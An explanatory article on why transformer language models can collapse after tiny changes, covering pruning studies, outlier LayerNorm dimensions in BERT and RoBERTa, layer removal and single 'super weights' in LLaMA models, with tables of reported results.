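# Why Transformers Can Collapse After Tiny Changes to Their Weights or Inputs

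## How a transformer works and why it seemed robust

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts missing or upcoming ones. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017, and nearly every large language model since then has used it. A transformer stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. BERT-base, a Google model from 2018, has 110 million of them, and current systems have many billions. Most transformers keep working after a large share of their weights are set to zero. But zeroing 48 chosen weights badly damages BERT-base, and in some larger models zeroing a single weight, called a "super weight", reduces the output to gibberish.

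### One token through one layer

The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base. A stack of layers (12 in BERT-base) then revises that vector. Each layer holds two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update and adds it to what came in:

$$x \leftarrow x + f(x)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

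Attention is the only step at which information moves between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector $q$ from the current token, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from every token it can draw on (all of them in BERT, only the current and earlier ones in GPT-style models). It scores each token by $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and passes the scores through the softmax function:

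$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The head's output is the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, which another matrix maps back into the residual stream. Each attention weight is an exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one, and a head always attends to something.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector with one or two matrices, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result to the original number of entries with a final matrix, the down-projection. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

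Between these steps comes normalization, which keeps the numbers at a standard size. BERT uses LayerNorm. For a vector with $m$ positions it computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ across the positions, and then

$$y_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{x_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is a learned scaling factor for position $j$, $\beta_j$ is a learned bias, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The Llama models and most of their successors use RMSNorm, which drops the centring and the bias:

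$$y_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Both formulas divide every entry of the vector by the same number, so a single large entry affects all the others. For example, ignoring the learned factors, RMSNorm divides the vector (1, 1, 1, 99) by about 49.5, which turns each 1 into about 0.02. If the 99 is replaced with zero, the divisor falls to about 0.87 and each 1 becomes about 1.15, some 57 times larger than before.

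Designs also differ in where they apply normalization. BERT is post-norm, which means it normalizes after adding each block's output. GPT-2 and most later models are pre-norm, which means they normalize only the copy that each block takes as input.

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + f(x)) \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

In a post-norm model, the residual stream itself passes through the normalization, so setting $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ to zero makes coordinate $j$ of the next block's input zero. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream remains unnormalized between blocks, and a very large value added by one layer can stay there for many layers.

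### Loss, perplexity and collapse

The usual measure of a language model is its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over the test tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 32,000, and a model that puts most of its probability on wrong tokens can have an even higher one.

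The conversion matters because losses look deceptively tame. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, measured a loss of 2.30 for the intact BERT-base on hidden words in Wikipedia text, which is a perplexity of about 10. With 48 parameters at zero the loss was 4.53. That is not quite double, but the perplexity is about 93, a ninefold rise. (Perplexities are comparable only for the same kind of model on the same test. BERT fills in blanks with the words on both sides in view, while a GPT-style model has only the words before.)

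Papers in this area use "collapse" for anything from a large drop in performance to total failure. A narrower definition is more useful. A model has collapsed when it fails on essentially all inputs, with perplexity up by orders of magnitude or accuracy near chance. Any lesser damage is degradation, even if it is severe. By that standard, BERT-base at 93 is severely degraded, and a Llama model whose perplexity rises from 5 to several thousand has collapsed.

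A model can also fail badly on particular inputs while working well on others, and its average accuracy can hide these failures. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied pruning, which means setting some of a trained model's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller. They trained 30 copies of each pruned and unpruned model and compared the majority answers. When half of BERT's weights were set to zero, the pruning method that reduced overall accuracy the least still changed the majority answer on 5% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. One pruned model classed "There is a woman painting" as contradicting a sentence about a woman painting a mural. Accuracy fell much further on the affected examples than on the whole test, partly because examples on which two models agree can hardly contribute to a difference between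 them. But the affected texts also tended to be longer and harder to read.

### BERT under the knife, 2019 and 2020

The belief that transformers are robust came largely from pruning experiments on BERT and other models of its time. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off attention heads in trained models without retraining them. They tested an English-to-French translation model by removing one head at a time from its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference to the translations, and removing four of those eight improved them. By removing the least important heads first, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before scores dropped noticeably.

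Individual weights seemed just as dispensable. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, deleted the weights closest to zero, a method called magnitude pruning, and then continued training. Deleting the first 30 to 40% of the weights did not hurt performance on the original word-filling task or on later tasks. Past 40%, the model got steadily worse.

Other groups studied the question using the lottery ticket hypothesis. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) had proposed that a large network contains a much smaller one that, trained by itself, does as well as the whole. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, looked for such subnetworks by training BERT on a task, deleting the smallest tenth of the remaining weights, resetting the rest to their pre-trained values and repeating. They found them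 on every task they tried, with 40% to 90% of the weights removed. On MNLI, a test of the same kind as SNLI, a BERT with 70% of its weights removed this way scored 82.6, compared with 82.4 for the full model. With 70% removed at random, the score was 67.5.

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) kept the heads and feed-forward blocks that pruning had marked as least useful. After fine-tuning, these "bad" subnetworks averaged 0.67 over nine language tasks, close to a good pre-BERT system (0.68) and well above always giving the most common answer (0.42).

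Much of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers retrained the model after the cut. Such an experiment tests whether the remaining weights can learn the job, which is easier than doing it without retraining. The serious exception comes from Michel and colleagues, who did not retrain. Cutting the last of the translation model's encoder-decoder attention layers (which link the output to the source sentence) down to its single best head lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

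### What current models tolerate

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, so later work pruned in one shot, without retraining. Weight size alone was a poor guide to which weights could be removed this way. A small weight that multiplies a huge input can matter more than a large weight that multiplies a tiny one, and large language models contain some huge internal values. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, a method called Wanda. After Wanda deleted half the weights in its linear layers, LLaMA-2-70B averaged 67.03% on seven tests, compared with 67.08% for the intact model. Pruning by weight size alone reduced the average to 60.93%.

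How much pruning a model tolerates depends heavily on the method. The figures below, from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), give the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B after pruning. The intact model's perplexity is 5.47. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. ETAPS, the paper's proposed method, prunes in stages while training a small fraction of the weights.

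| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.00 | 6.92 | 7.00 | 6.66 |
| 60% | 1,920 | 10.79 | 10.20 | 7.69 |
| 70% | 50,000 | 77.08 | 27.77 | 10.99 |
| 80% | 110,000 | 2,226 | 119.4 | 14.17 |
| 90% | 48,000 | 6,477 | 1,369 | 20.98 |

Removing 70% of a model's weights by magnitude pruning makes it worse than uniform guessing over its 32,000-token vocabulary, while removing the same share with ETAPS only doubles its perplexity. You can't predict much about the damage from the share of weights removed unless you also know which weights were removed and whether the rest could adapt.

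The effect of pruning also depends on the task. In *SpenseGPT* (2026), Qwen3-32B averaged 71.68 on four demanding tests that included competition mathematics and programming. Deleting half of its feed-forward weights with SparseGPT lowered the average to 60.27, and deleting half with Wanda lowered it to 18.96. This model differs from Sun and colleagues' LLaMA, so the results aren't directly comparable, but pruning seems to lower scores much more on tests that require long worked answers than on multiple choice. Larger models also lose less. When *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removed 50% of a model in whole structural units, Qwen3-32B's score on simpler tests fell from 72.12% to 66.48%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 65.38% to 47.63%.

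Whole layers can also be removed. *QTALE* (2026) gives the standard explanation that each layer only adds an increment to the residual stream, so skipping a layer whose output is nearly the same as its input changes little. The paper puts the usual limit at around 20% of the layers, but easier tasks allow more. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) removed up to 30% of the layers with almost no loss in performance when the model only had to produce vectors for comparing texts and was then trained for 1,000 steps.

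Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of removing layers in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They divided the layers of four models into groups, mostly of two, and tried every combination of removals up to a limit, producing about 53,000 pruned models. The best way to drop 8 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers raised its perplexity from 15.0 to 23.1, or to 19.1 when a fitted linear map replaced the missing layers. But every model had a few groups they call critical, meaning that removing any one of them alone more than doubled the perplexity. Qwen3-14B had 3 critical groups out of 20, and Gemma-3-4B had 5 out of 17. Critical groups were usually among the first layers.

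Two other studies support this. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and removing some layers sharply lowered the scores on mathematics and code. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) describes models that stayed robust as layers were removed, then failed abruptly once pruning reached the early-to-middle layers.

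The experts in mixture-of-experts models look like the most dispensable parts. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) deleted half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and performance on code generation fell by at most 2%. *OMP-MoE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's average score on six tests fell from 0.640 to 0.597. When an older method halved the number by merging experts, the same model scored 0.339, about what guessing would score on those tests.

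### Average tolerance and the worst single removal

None of these results rules out a single weight whose removal would ruin the model. A pruning experiment shows that some large set of weights can be removed with little change in the loss. A model is fragile if removing some tiny set raises the loss enormously. Both can be true of the same model, and the better a pruning method is, the less we can infer about fragility from its success, because the method is designed to keep the weights that matter.

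Deleting parameters at random is also unlikely to reveal the few that matter. Suppose that 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters were indispensable. Someone who zeroed 48 parameters at random would have roughly one chance in 48,000 of hitting any of them, and could repeat the experiment many times and still wrongly conclude that the model tolerates the loss of any 48 parameters.

The pruning studies also left out the normalization parameters, because these make up so little of a model that deleting them saves almost no memory. Gordon and colleagues pruned BERT's word embeddings and the six large matrices in each layer, and Sun and colleagues pruned only linear layers. All 48 parameters that Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed in BERT-base were normalization scaling factors and biases.

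## Disabling a few dozen parameters in BERT and its relatives

Each layer of BERT-base contains two LayerNorms, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. The second, called the output LayerNorm, produces the vector that the next layer receives. It has a scaling factor and a bias for each of the vector's 768 positions. In layer 11, the scaling factors average 0.817, with a standard deviation of 0.062, and the biases average −0.040, with a standard deviation of 0.068. But at position 308, the scaling factor is 1.671, about 14 standard deviations above the mean, and the bias is −0.667, about 9 standard deviations below it. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for such positions in six models of the BERT family and set the scaling factors and biases there to zero.

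### Finding and disabling an outlier dimension

Under the paper's rule, a dimension is an outlier if both its scaling factor and its bias lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381 (counting from zero). Based on the parameter values in the paper's appendix, 308 passes the three-deviation test in 8 of the 12 layers and 381 in 7.

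The same rule worked for BERT-small, BERT-medium and the multilingual mBERT. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the team lowered the required share of layers to a third. For RoBERTa, a BERT-style model that Facebook researchers trained longer and on more text, the team lowered the threshold to two standard deviations. These adjustments make the definition rather loose. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) tightened it by counting only dimensions whose removal is at least five times as damaging to accuracy on a test task. Removing an outlier dimension is then damaging by definition, so the interesting findings are how few dimensions qualify and how much damage their removal does.

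An outlier scaling factor can be unusually small. At position 381, the scaling factor is among the ten smallest of the 768 in every layer. In layer 11 it is 0.185, and the bias at the same position is 1.234, the largest in the layer. Normalized values between −2 and 2 therefore produce outputs between 0.86 and 1.60 at this position, compared with −4.0 to 2.7 at position 308 in the same layer.

To disable an outlier dimension, the team set its scaling factor and bias to zero in the output LayerNorm of every layer. With two parameters per layer, 12 layers and two dimensions, the count for BERT-base is

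$$2 \times 12 \times 2 = 48$$

or about 0.00004% of the model. Because BERT is post-norm, the next layer then receives a zero at that position for every token, where it used to receive a large value. The other entries come out of the LayerNorm unchanged, because it computes the mean and variance before it applies the scaling factors.

Other parts of BERT-base, including the final matrix of the feed-forward blocks, also have unusual weights at positions 308 and 381. But in preliminary experiments, zeroing the weights at those positions in the linear layers or in the input embeddings made no significant difference, probably because the LayerNorm that follows has its own large bias and restores much of the value. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), in its summary of earlier work, attributes BERT's outliers mainly to the LayerNorm parameters.

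### Predicting hidden words

The first test was BERT's original training task. The team hid 15% of the tokens in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the loss on them. As a control, it zeroed the same number of randomly chosen parameters and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss, intact | Loss, random positions | Loss, outlier dimensions | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, outlier dimensions |
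|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 | 9.6 | 19 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 7.4 | 25 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 | 10 | 93 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 | 9.8 | 242 |
| mBERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 | 6.9 | 1,012 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 | 7.3 | 2,566 |

Perplexity barely changed in the random controls. With the outlier dimensions zeroed, it rose about 350-fold for RoBERTa and about 150-fold for mBERT, which counts as collapse on this task. The four English BERT models degraded but did not collapse, although the damage to BERT-large was severe. Even RoBERTa's perplexity stayed well below the roughly 50,000 that uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give.

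Among those four BERT models, the damage grows with size. Perplexity roughly doubles in BERT-small and rises about 25-fold in BERT-large. Pruning shows the reverse pattern, in which larger models usually suffer less damage. The larger models here also had more parameters disabled, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no reason to expect that size alone protects a model.

A single dimension accounts for much of the harm. In RoBERTa, zeroing the 24 parameters of the worst dimension raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. (The paper's text says that 24 parameters nearly quadruple the loss, but its table shows that this requires zeroing all 48.) In BERT-base, disabling dimension 308 alone raised the loss by 1.0 and disabling 381 alone raised it by only 0.1, but disabling both raised it by 2.2. Each dimension seems to partly compensate when the other is disabled.

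The sample outputs show the failure more clearly than the averages. One passage praised the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, a hidden word, and horror. The intact RoBERTa correctly filled in "action", as did a RoBERTa with 48 random parameters set to zero. Without its outlier dimensions, RoBERTa filled in "dinner". It also failed to reproduce words that weren't hidden, and turned the film's title into "{ lock". BERT-base did somewhat better, still filling many blanks with ordinary English words, but they often made no sense in the sentence.

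### Task scores and recovery by fine-tuning

The team then fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language tests. In most runs they zeroed the outlier dimensions after fine-tuning, but in some they did so beforehand to see whether the model could still learn the task. The scores below are calculated from the baselines and drops reported in the paper.

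| Task | Intact | 308 zeroed after | 381 zeroed after | Both zeroed after | Both zeroed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | 65.4 | 84.4 | 44.7 | 87.2 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 56.8 | 54.6 | 34.6 | 24.5 | 53.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | 84.1 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 56.2 | 82.7 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 90.8 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | 88.8 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
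| QNLI (questions and answers) | 90.6 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 88.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 61.7 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 61.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

The largest drops were 44.1 points on STS-B, 32.3 on CoLA and 27.9 on MNLI, whereas zeroing random pairs of dimensions lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on any task. Despite the large losses, most of the damaged models still scored above chance. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, the damaged model scored 56.2%, compared with about 33% for guessing. STS-B and CoLA are scored by correlation, so a model with no skill would score zero. Scores fell to about chance only on RTE, where BERT-base had not been far above chance to begin with.

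Removing dimension 308 hurt word prediction and STS-B much more than removing 381 did, but removing 381 did more harm to CoLA, MNLI and QQP. Again, removing both often lowered performance by more than the sum of the separate losses. On SST-2, removing the dimensions one at a time lowered the score by 0.6 and 3.4 points, while removing both lowered it by 20.8.

The last column of the table shows perhaps the most informative result in the paper. When the team zeroed both dimensions before fine-tuning, the model recovered almost completely, losing between 0.7 and 2.9 points depending on the task. The average loss is 1.5 points in the table, though the paper's text gives 1.1.

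When fine-tuning brought the STS-B score from 44.7 back up to 87.2, the other 110 million parameters must have adjusted to work without the two dimensions, because the updates were too few and too small to restore the missing parameters to any useful degree. STS-B has about 5,700 training pairs, so four passes in batches of 64 make about 360 updates. At the team's learning rate of 0.00005, the usual optimizer could move each parameter by about 0.02 in total, and the scaling factors it would have had to restore were between 0.2 and 1.7.

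This means the knowledge needed for the tasks was still in the model, or at least easy to relearn, but it doesn't prove that nothing was lost. Kovaleva and colleagues expected a strong recovery, because even a BERT with random weights can learn GLUE tasks fairly well through fine-tuning alone. A harder test would be to continue the original word-prediction training with the two dimensions held at zero and check whether perplexity returns to 10.

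### Size, position and layer

The 48 parameters might be important because their values are extreme, or because they occupy the same positions in layer after layer. To test these explanations separately, the team zeroed the 24 LayerNorm pairs with the largest scaling factors anywhere in BERT-base, and in another test the 24 pairs with the largest biases. Zeroing the pairs with the largest scaling factors raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.74 (a perplexity of 15), and zeroing those with the largest biases raised it to 3.42 (31). Zeroing the two outlier dimensions raised it to 4.53 (93).

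The contrast is probably larger than it appears in these figures, because the groups overlap. In 8 of the 12 layers, the largest bias is at position 308 or 381, so selecting large biases also selects many of the outlier parameters. The experiment therefore can't isolate the harm from large parameters at scattered positions, but it supports the paper's conclusion that size alone is not enough and that consistency across layers matters.

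The results by layer point the same way. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the two dimensions in only some layers of BERT-base:

| Layers changed | Parameters zeroed | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.33 | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.40 | 11 |
| 11–12 | 8 | 2.67 | 14 |
| 9–12 | 16 | 2.81 | 17 |
| 7–12 | 24 | 2.87 | 18 |
| 1–12 | 48 | 4.53 | 93 |

Changing the last six layers produced only about a quarter of the total rise in loss. Either the early layers matter more or the damage compounds from one layer to the next, and the table doesn't show which. Puccetti and colleagues partly addressed this question by zeroing each dimension in one layer at a time. Zeroing dimension 381 did the most harm in layers 4 to 6, while zeroing dimension 308 did the most harm to word prediction near the end of the model. The small effect in layer 12 is easier to explain, because only the part of the model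 that turns the final vector into word predictions receives the altered vector.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In layer 11 of BERT, a single position accounted for 88% of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. They zeroed the same kind of LayerNorm parameters, one position in one layer at a time, in the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and measured how far the predicted probabilities shifted. The positions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions in the same way, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. This is consistent with the severe damage described above, because zeroing a position in one late layer can do limited harm even if zeroing it in all twelve layers does severe harm.

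### Removing the values from the output only

Zeroing the same positions in vectors already extracted from the model often does little harm and can even help. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, independently found extreme values in BERT and RoBERTa at about the same time. They left the models intact and zeroed, or "clipped", the extreme values only in the extracted vectors. Simple classifiers did about as well with the clipped vectors as with the originals. On SST-2, accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa. When they compared sentences by cosine similarity, clipping raised the correlation with human ratings on STS-B from 58.6 to 63.1 for BERT and from 56.6 to 60.6 for RoBERTa.

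BERT's later layers depend on the extreme values, although a classifier can do without them. These values most likely play some role in the model's internal computation but carry little of the information that the tasks require. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) partly supports this interpretation. The study tested how well fine-tuned models could solve each task using only the output position that varied most. On QNLI, this restriction reduced BERT's performance by 22.66% and RoBERTa's by 33.67%, so one position was far from sufficient. But it reduced GPT-2's performance by only 2.16% and that of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, by only 3.42%. In those two models, fine-tuning had apparently put nearly the whole answer into one position, so zeroing that position after fine-tuning would delete the answer.

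A model's output vectors can also be a misleading guide to its fragility. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined sentence vectors from 19 models. In nine of them, a single position held more than 1% of the total variance, and removing the dominant directions from their output restored most of the quality that cosine similarity had lost. The other ten, including mBERT, had well-spread variance. Yet zeroing 72 of mBERT's parameters raises its perplexity to about 1,000, a worse result than for any of the English BERTs.

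### Five more runs and a RoBERTa that collapses

The original task scores came from a single initialization, and small GLUE tasks are noisy, so Puccetti and colleagues repeated the BERT-base experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Zeroing both outlier dimensions lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.3. SST-2 accuracy fell from 92.8% to 76.0%, and the CoLA score fell from 56.9 to 15.9. Zeroing two random dimensions instead left MNLI accuracy at 84.5%.

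The replication confirms the effect, but some of the individual figures vary widely between runs. The STS-B score fell to 35.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.3, so the original drop of 44.1 points was only one of a wide range of possible results. The MRPC score fell from 84.3% to 55.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 16.3. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so the damaged model did worse on average than one that labeled every pair a paraphrase.

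RoBERTa fared much worse. With dimensions 77 and 588 zeroed, the team recorded the following scores:

| Task | RoBERTa, intact | Both dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.6 | 44.9 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 50.6 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 51.6 |
| CoLA | 58.3 | 12.6 |
| STS-B | 89.1 | 5.4 |
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 68.8 |

QNLI and RTE have two possible answers each, so RoBERTa did no better than chance on both, and its similarity ratings on STS-B had almost no relation to the human ones. Together with the 350-fold rise in perplexity, this is close to a complete collapse, although RoBERTa still performed above chance on SST-2 and MNLI. Nearly all of the harm came from disabling dimension 588. With only dimension 77 disabled, RoBERTa still scored 85.5% on MNLI.

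The same 48-parameter change degrades BERT-base and almost completely breaks RoBERTa. Kovaleva and colleagues pointed out that partial damage is also dangerous, because an attacker could alter a few weights to make a model worse without breaking it outright, and the owner might not notice for some time. They recommended storing checksums of model files somewhere safe and comparing them with those of the deployed copy.

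### When the outliers appear in training

Nobody designs these dimensions, and their positions differ from one trained model to the next. Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers at different positions, and with different signs, in the BERT-base files from Google and from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though both models have the same design. Luo and colleagues found the most extreme value in their copy of BERT-base at position 557. In the public RoBERTa they found extremes at 588 and 77, but when they trained a RoBERTa themselves, the main one was at 81. The positions seem to depend on the random numbers used to start training.

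To see when this happens, Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium from scratch on a collection of books and saved a copy every 2,000 steps. After about 50,000 steps, scaling factors and biases began to drift from their starting values, and the loss began to fall at roughly the same point. By the end of training, one position, 417, met the three-deviation test, compared with two in the published BERT-medium.

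Puccetti and colleagues noted that the warm-up, an opening phase in which the size of the training updates gradually increases, ended at about the same step, which could also explain the timing. They ran a better test on a full BERT-base. Google researchers had trained five copies of that model from different random starting points and released intermediate checkpoints up to step 2,000,000. Puccetti's team took one of the five, whose outliers were at positions 218 and 674, fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and then zeroed the outliers.

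- The damage became clear after step 80,000 for position 218, and for both positions together. Zeroing 674 alone had no comparable effect.
- Up to about step 1,000,000, the intact model kept improving, to 83.5%, while the model without its outliers got worse. Dependence on the outliers grew as the model became more capable.
- In the second million steps, the intact model gained only about one more point. Accuracy without the outliers slowly rose again, but it varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints.

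The late recovery comes from a single training run and has no good explanation yet. The earlier changes are more informative. The weakness is absent at the start, appears within the first 5% of a long training run, and then deepens for hundreds of thousands of steps, so training must keep reinforcing its cause, or at least not correct it.

### Other designs, old and new

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested four models outside the immediate BERT family, and found in each a few dimensions that did much more harm than the rest when disabled. For ELECTRA they used the generator, a small BERT-like part of the model that fills in blanks. XLNet predicts words in shuffled order, and BART reads a text and writes a new one, in this case a summary. Disabling two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA, from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet and from 3.1 to 4.4 in BART. Perplexity rose 27-fold in ELECTRA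 and 25-fold in XLNet. But these models had high losses even when intact, with perplexities above 100 for ELECTRA and XLNet, so they are hard to compare with BERT.

GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so its layers don't end with a LayerNorm. Instead, the team took the last matrix of every feed-forward block and zeroed the weights that write to one position in the token vectors. This raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six positions raised the perplexity more than 300-fold. The authors suggest that GPT-2 resisted the loss of one position because of its size, 770 million parameters, but the pre-norm design could equally be responsible, since the experiment changed both at once. The experiment also disabled far more than a few dozen parameters: about 185,000 weights, or 0.024% of the total, for one position and over a million for six. It therefore shows that GPT-2 depends heavily on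 a few positions in its token vectors, but not that disabling a tiny number of weights could make it collapse.

The distinction matters for newer encoders, the BERT-style models that read a whole text at once, because most of them now use GPT-2's arrangement. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which is pre-norm and has no LayerNorm biases. The models in *NeoBERT* (2025) and *m3BERT* (2026) combine pre-norm with RMSNorm, and *EuroBERT* (2025) also uses RMSNorm.

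No one seems to have published an outlier-removal test on ModernBERT, and the 2021 method would not work in the same way. ModernBERT lacks the biases that method zeroes, and because it is a pre-norm model, zeroing a scaling factor would leave the outlier value in the residual stream. A fair equivalent would zero the outlier's position in the residual stream after every layer and measure the loss on hidden words, with random positions as a control.

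## Collapse from removing one weight in large language models

A group at Fudan University changed one of the 13 billion parameters in LLaMA-2-13B, and the model's perplexity on Chinese text rose from 5.865 to 83,224, which is worse than uniform guessing. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2023) describes the experiment, and *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) extends it.

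The group was not looking for a single parameter. It wanted to know whether some part of the model handles language in general, so it trained LLaMA-2 further on six languages and looked for the weights that mattered in all of them. In the 2024 version, it scored each weight $\theta_j$ by

$$I_j \approx |g_j \, \theta_j|$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Zeroing the top-scoring 3% of each matrix raised perplexity above 16,000 in all 30 test languages, while zeroing a random 3% raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Chinese only from 8.7 to 9.8.

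The high-scoring weights clustered in a few rows and columns, which suggested that a few positions in the token vector mattered far more than the rest. The 13B model's token vectors have 5,120 positions, and two of them, 2100 and 4743, stood out when the team scrambled one position at a time. The team then changed single RMSNorm scaling factors, in the normalization that precedes the attention block. Training starts each of these factors at 1, and the "reset" below puts it back there. (Layers count from zero.)

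| Scaling factor changed | Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.865 |
| Layer 1, position 2100 | Reset to 1 | 83,224 |
| Layer 1, position 2100 | Multiplied by 10 | 4,363 |
| Layer 1, position 2100 | Multiplied by 4 | 258 |
| Layer 0, position 2100 | Reset to 1 | 5.866 |
| Layer 1, position 2800 | Reset to 1 | 5.860 |
| Layer 1, position 4200 | Reset to 1 | 5.858 |

The intact model continued "Fudan University is located in" with "Shanghai". Multiplying the factor by four made the model produce fragments such as "tet tet at tete tette".

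This collapse came from changing one parameter rather than removing it, and the published tests don't include setting the factor to zero. Resetting the factor to 1 did more harm than multiplying it by ten, so its learned value was probably below 0.1. If so, the model had learned to keep the value at position 2100 small at this point, and the reset made it more than ten times its usual size.

The same team also ran a version of the harder recovery test that the BERT studies left out. They zeroed the top-scoring 1% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, then trained the model on Chinese text. When all the weights could change, 2,000 samples were enough to bring perplexity to 6.1 on Chinese and 14.4 on English, about the same as in the intact model. When the zeroed weights were held at zero, 200,000 samples restored performance on Chinese but left perplexity on English at 5,302. That 1% is tens of millions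 of weights, so the result doesn't show how well a model could adapt to permanently losing just one.

### Locating a super weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, did remove single weights, which they named "super weights". Every one they found was in the down-projection of a feed-forward block. For token $i$, that matrix computes position $j$ of the block's output as

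$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the $k$-th value entering the matrix and $W_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to position $j$. The sum has thousands of terms, and normally no single term matters much. But if one input and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than the others, their product dominates:

$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

For example, suppose four inputs are 0.5, −1, 200 and 0.3, and their weights are 1.8, 0.01, 1.5 and −0.03. The output, their weighted sum, is about 300.9. Zeroing the largest weight, 1.8, lowers the output only to about 300, while zeroing the slightly smaller 1.5 lowers it to about 0.9.

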